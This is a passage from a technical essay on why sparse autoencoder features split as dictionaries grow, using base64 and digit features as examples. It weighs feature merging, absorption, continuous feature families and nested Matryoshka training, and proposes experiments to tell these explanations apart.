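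They reply that the model itself may benefit from representing the combination. If it represented "the" and physics separately, its logits would be the sum of one effect that promotes whatever follows "the" and another that promotes whatever occurs in physics. A separate feature for "the" in physics isn't limited to this sum, so it allows sharper predictions. They believe this is at least part of the explanation.

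Adding the effects of two general features can give a wrong prediction after a digit in base64. Percent signs often follow digits in ordinary text but never occur in base64. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general digit feature raises the percent sign's score by 3 and a general base64 feature lowers it by 8. The effects add up to −5 after a digit in a base64 string, compared with −8 after a letter. The percent sign's predicted probability is therefore about 20 times as high after the digit, although it is impossible in both places. A feature for digits in base64 could remove this difference.

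For base64, however, this advantage may be small. The model could lower the percent sign's score further in all base64 with almost no harm to its predictions. It also doesn't need a separate feature to suppress digits after a lone digit, since that rule holds in all text. The most striking fact about A/1/2364 is that it promotes digits much less than A/1/2357 does, but one would expect the same difference from a general base64 feature plus a general digit feature. The difference shows that the model's output depends on the distinction, but not that the model has a single unit for it.

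A test of this wouldn't need an autoencoder. Researchers could average the MLP's activations over four kinds of token and calculate

```
interaction  =  x(digit, base64)  −  x(letter, base64)
                −  x(digit, other text)  +  x(letter, other text)
```

If base64 and digits each add their own direction independently, the four averages cancel and the interaction is zero. If the model represents digits in base64 as something extra, the interaction is the direction of that extra part. The interaction is unlikely to be exactly zero in a layer of ReLU neurons, so researchers would also have to calculate its effect on the logits. A large interaction that changed the logits of base64 tokens in a sensible way would favour a separate feature, while a small one with no clear effect would favour merging.

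Counting active features could also help distinguish these explanations. If the dictionary merged two features, then on single digits in base64, both A/0/45 and a general digit feature should be active in A/0, while mostly A/1/2364 alone should be active in A/1.

The ASCII feature needs a different test because a string can't encode text in base64 without being base64, so the fourth kind of token in the formula doesn't exist. One can describe the model as having a general base64 feature plus an adjustment for encoded text, or as having one feature for random-looking base64 and another for encoded text. Both descriptions fit the activations equally well if the adjustment always has the same strength relative to the base64 feature.

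However, the strengths of the general feature and the adjustment might vary separately. Researchers could test this by encoding mixtures of text and random bytes in different proportions. If the activations varied in two independent ways, one fixed direction for encoded text would reconstruct them poorly, and a general feature plus an adjustment would describe them better.

### Absorption

A/1/2357 does not fire on single digits, which resembles a pattern that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) attributes to the sparsity penalty. In that pattern, a feature that seems to represent a general property fails to fire in some cases where the property is present, because a narrower feature fires instead.

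Absorption gives the same reduction as merging, from 2 to 1.41, but doesn't require an extra place in the dictionary. If the narrower property never occurs without the general one, the dictionary can add the general direction to the narrower feature and switch off the general feature whenever the narrower one fires.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data made from four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the other three 5% of the time each. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four dictionary entries recovered them perfectly. The team then made one of the rarer features occur only together with the common one. The entry for the common feature now fired only when that rarer feature was absent, and the direction of the rarer feature's entry was the sum of the two features' directions.

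They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B with a spelling task, in which the model had to name the first letter of a word. To check whether the model had this information, they trained a simple classifier on its activations for each letter. Feature 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary seemed to represent words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. Feature 1085, a feature for the word "short", fired instead.

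The team then showed that the "short" feature served the same function as the main S feature. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the main S feature's value, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Ablation no longer had a significant effect when the team first removed the part of the feature's direction that pointed along the classifier's direction.

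Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer features active per token. The base64 features fit this pattern, since gaps have been reported for A/1/2357, which is in the larger dictionary, but not for A/0/45.

"A Is for Absorption" doesn't count every split as absorption. In another dictionary, one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and a second on tokens starting with a capital "L". The paper treats this as ordinary splitting, because both halves are easy to describe and together cover the letter. A/1/2357 and A/1/2364 look more like this pair than like the features for S and "short". A/1/2357 has unexplained exceptions if it is labeled "base64", but almost none if it is labeled "letters in base64". The Arabic feature that doesn't fire on the prefix "al-" is closer to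 the "short" case, because no one would guess the exception from the feature's other examples.

The ASCII feature fits absorption less well. If it had taken over from A/1/2357 on encoded text, A/1/2357 should not fire there, but thebasepoint's description implies that both features do. However, A/1/2357 might fire more weakly on encoded text, which would be partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues' measure doesn't count such cases because it requires the main feature not to fire at all.

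Researchers could repeat the "short" experiment on single digits in base64. They would ablate A/1/2364 and measure how much less likely base64 tokens became, then repeat the ablation after removing the component of its direction along A/0/45, the general base64 feature in the smaller dictionary. If the effect on base64 tokens disappeared, A/1/2364 would be promoting them through the general base64 direction, as absorption requires. For the ASCII feature, researchers could encode text and random bytes and compare how strongly A/1/2357 fires on the same letter tokens in each.

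A positive result for digits would not show whether the model has a separate feature for digits in base64, because two features in a cluster would also share most of their direction. The interaction test above addresses that question more directly.

### Continuous families of features

The explanations so far treat each feature as a separate item with one direction and a strength. Bricken and colleagues also raise the possibility of feature manifolds, which are continuous families of directions, and suggest that these might explain why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. A continuous family has no single correct division into features, just as one can divide a colour wheel into six colours or sixty.

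In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes on points from a circle, a simple feature manifold. Larger dictionaries covered the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. The loss fell because of the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the feature activations. If a point of length 1 lies halfway between two perpendicular features, representing it with both takes activations that sum to 1.41. With a single feature pointing straight at it, the activation is only 1.

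One concern is that large dictionaries might use their features to divide common families more finely instead of representing rare features. In one simulation, a single continuous family took up so much of a 100-million-feature dictionary that the dictionary captured only 3 million distinct features.

However, all the points on the circle were the same distance from the centre, so every feature always had the same strength. When the team let this distance vary from 0.5 to 2, the dictionaries stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension. A family in two dimensions would then use only about four features, no matter how large the dictionary was.

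The encoder's design plausibly explains this. To fire only on a short arc, a feature has to subtract a constant from its reading. With a constant of 0.9, it fires on points of length 1 within 26 degrees of its direction, on points of length 2 within 63 degrees, and never on points of length 0.5. Narrow features therefore work much better when strength is constant.

Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and it is clearly the better assumption for base64, since A/1/2357 fires strongly on some tokens and weakly on others. If the toy result holds in real models, a continuous family is unlikely to produce an unlimited number of base64 features. They stress that they haven't settled the question for real models, because the shapes of the families and the frequencies of the features are unknown.

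The feature for single digits in base64 doesn't fit naturally into a continuous family, because a token either is a digit or isn't. The ASCII feature fits better, because a model can be more or less confident that a string encodes text, and its confidence might rise gradually as more familiar fragments appear. If so, larger dictionaries should have features for intermediate cases, and activity should shift from one feature to its neighbour as the proportion of text to random bytes in a string changes.

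Bricken and colleagues published examples for dictionaries larger than A/2, and counting the base64 features in those dictionaries would also help. If the number levelled off as the dictionaries grew, the family would be unlikely to be endlessly divisible. If it kept growing, merging could still be the reason, so one would need to check whether neighbouring features were ever closer than their descriptions could explain.

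Michaud and colleagues looked for features with very close neighbours in public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Most dictionaries had few, but some contained between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one dictionary they examined, the neighbour was always dead, meaning that it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the surviving features responded to single digits or single letters. The team has no explanation for this but wonders whether the dictionary began to divide a continuous family during training, and one feature of each pair then died.

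Nothing suggests that these features are specific to encoded strings, so they may be unrelated to the base64 digit feature. Gemma's tokenizer keeps every digit separate, so single-digit tokens occur in all kinds of text.

### Training dictionaries that split less

If the training method causes splitting, changing it should reduce splitting without any change to the model. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with a design named after Russian nesting dolls. Their dictionary has 65,536 features, arranged so that the first 2,048 also form a complete dictionary, as do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Training adds up the squared errors of all five:

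```
L  =  ‖x − x̂(first 2,048)‖²  +  …  +  ‖x − x̂(all 65,536)‖²
```

Suppose a general feature for words starting with S is among the first 2,048, and a feature for "short" comes much later. If the general feature did not fire on "short", the full dictionary could still reconstruct the word, but the smallest dictionary could not represent its first letter. The smallest dictionary's error would rise, so training encourages the general feature to keep firing.

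The team trained these dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile, and compared them with ordinary ones on Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task. The table shows the results with about 40 features active per token. The ordinary dictionary is a BatchTopK dictionary, which sets the average number of active features directly instead of using an L1 penalty.

| | Matryoshka | Ordinary |
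|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Because both dictionaries describe the same model, most of the gaps in the ordinary one must come from how it was trained. This is strong evidence that the training method causes absorption, at least for first letters. It also shows that an L1 penalty isn't necessary for absorption, since any limit on the number of active features creates a similar incentive. The improved dictionary takes about 50% longer to train, and its reconstruction is slightly worse.

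Nested training favours general features, just as ordinary training favours narrow ones, so these results don't show that the general features are the ones the model itself uses. Even if a model had a separate feature for digits in base64, a Matryoshka dictionary might represent it as a general base64 feature plus a correction.

A second study, *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025), is less favourable to the nested design. It compared nested dictionaries with ordinary ones cut down to the required size by keeping the features with the highest average squared activation. The nested dictionaries reconstructed the activations better and preserved more of the model's ability to predict text, but the features in the cut-down ones were more interpretable.

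Bussmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that nested features were about as interpretable as those in ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries, and that reconstruction was slightly worse. The two studies used different layers and types of dictionary, and Peter and Søgaard trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as Bussmann and colleagues. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

Neither study reports what happens to encoded-text features, but the one-layer transformer would be a good model for testing this. A Matryoshka dictionary whose smallest part had 512 features would probably contain a general base64 feature like A/0/45 that also fires on single digits. A later digit feature would then fire alongside it and represent only the difference. Removing features from an ordinary dictionary, however, could leave single digits with no base64 feature. If one removed A/1/2364 from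 A/1 because digits are rarer than letters, A/1/2357 would still not fire on single digits.
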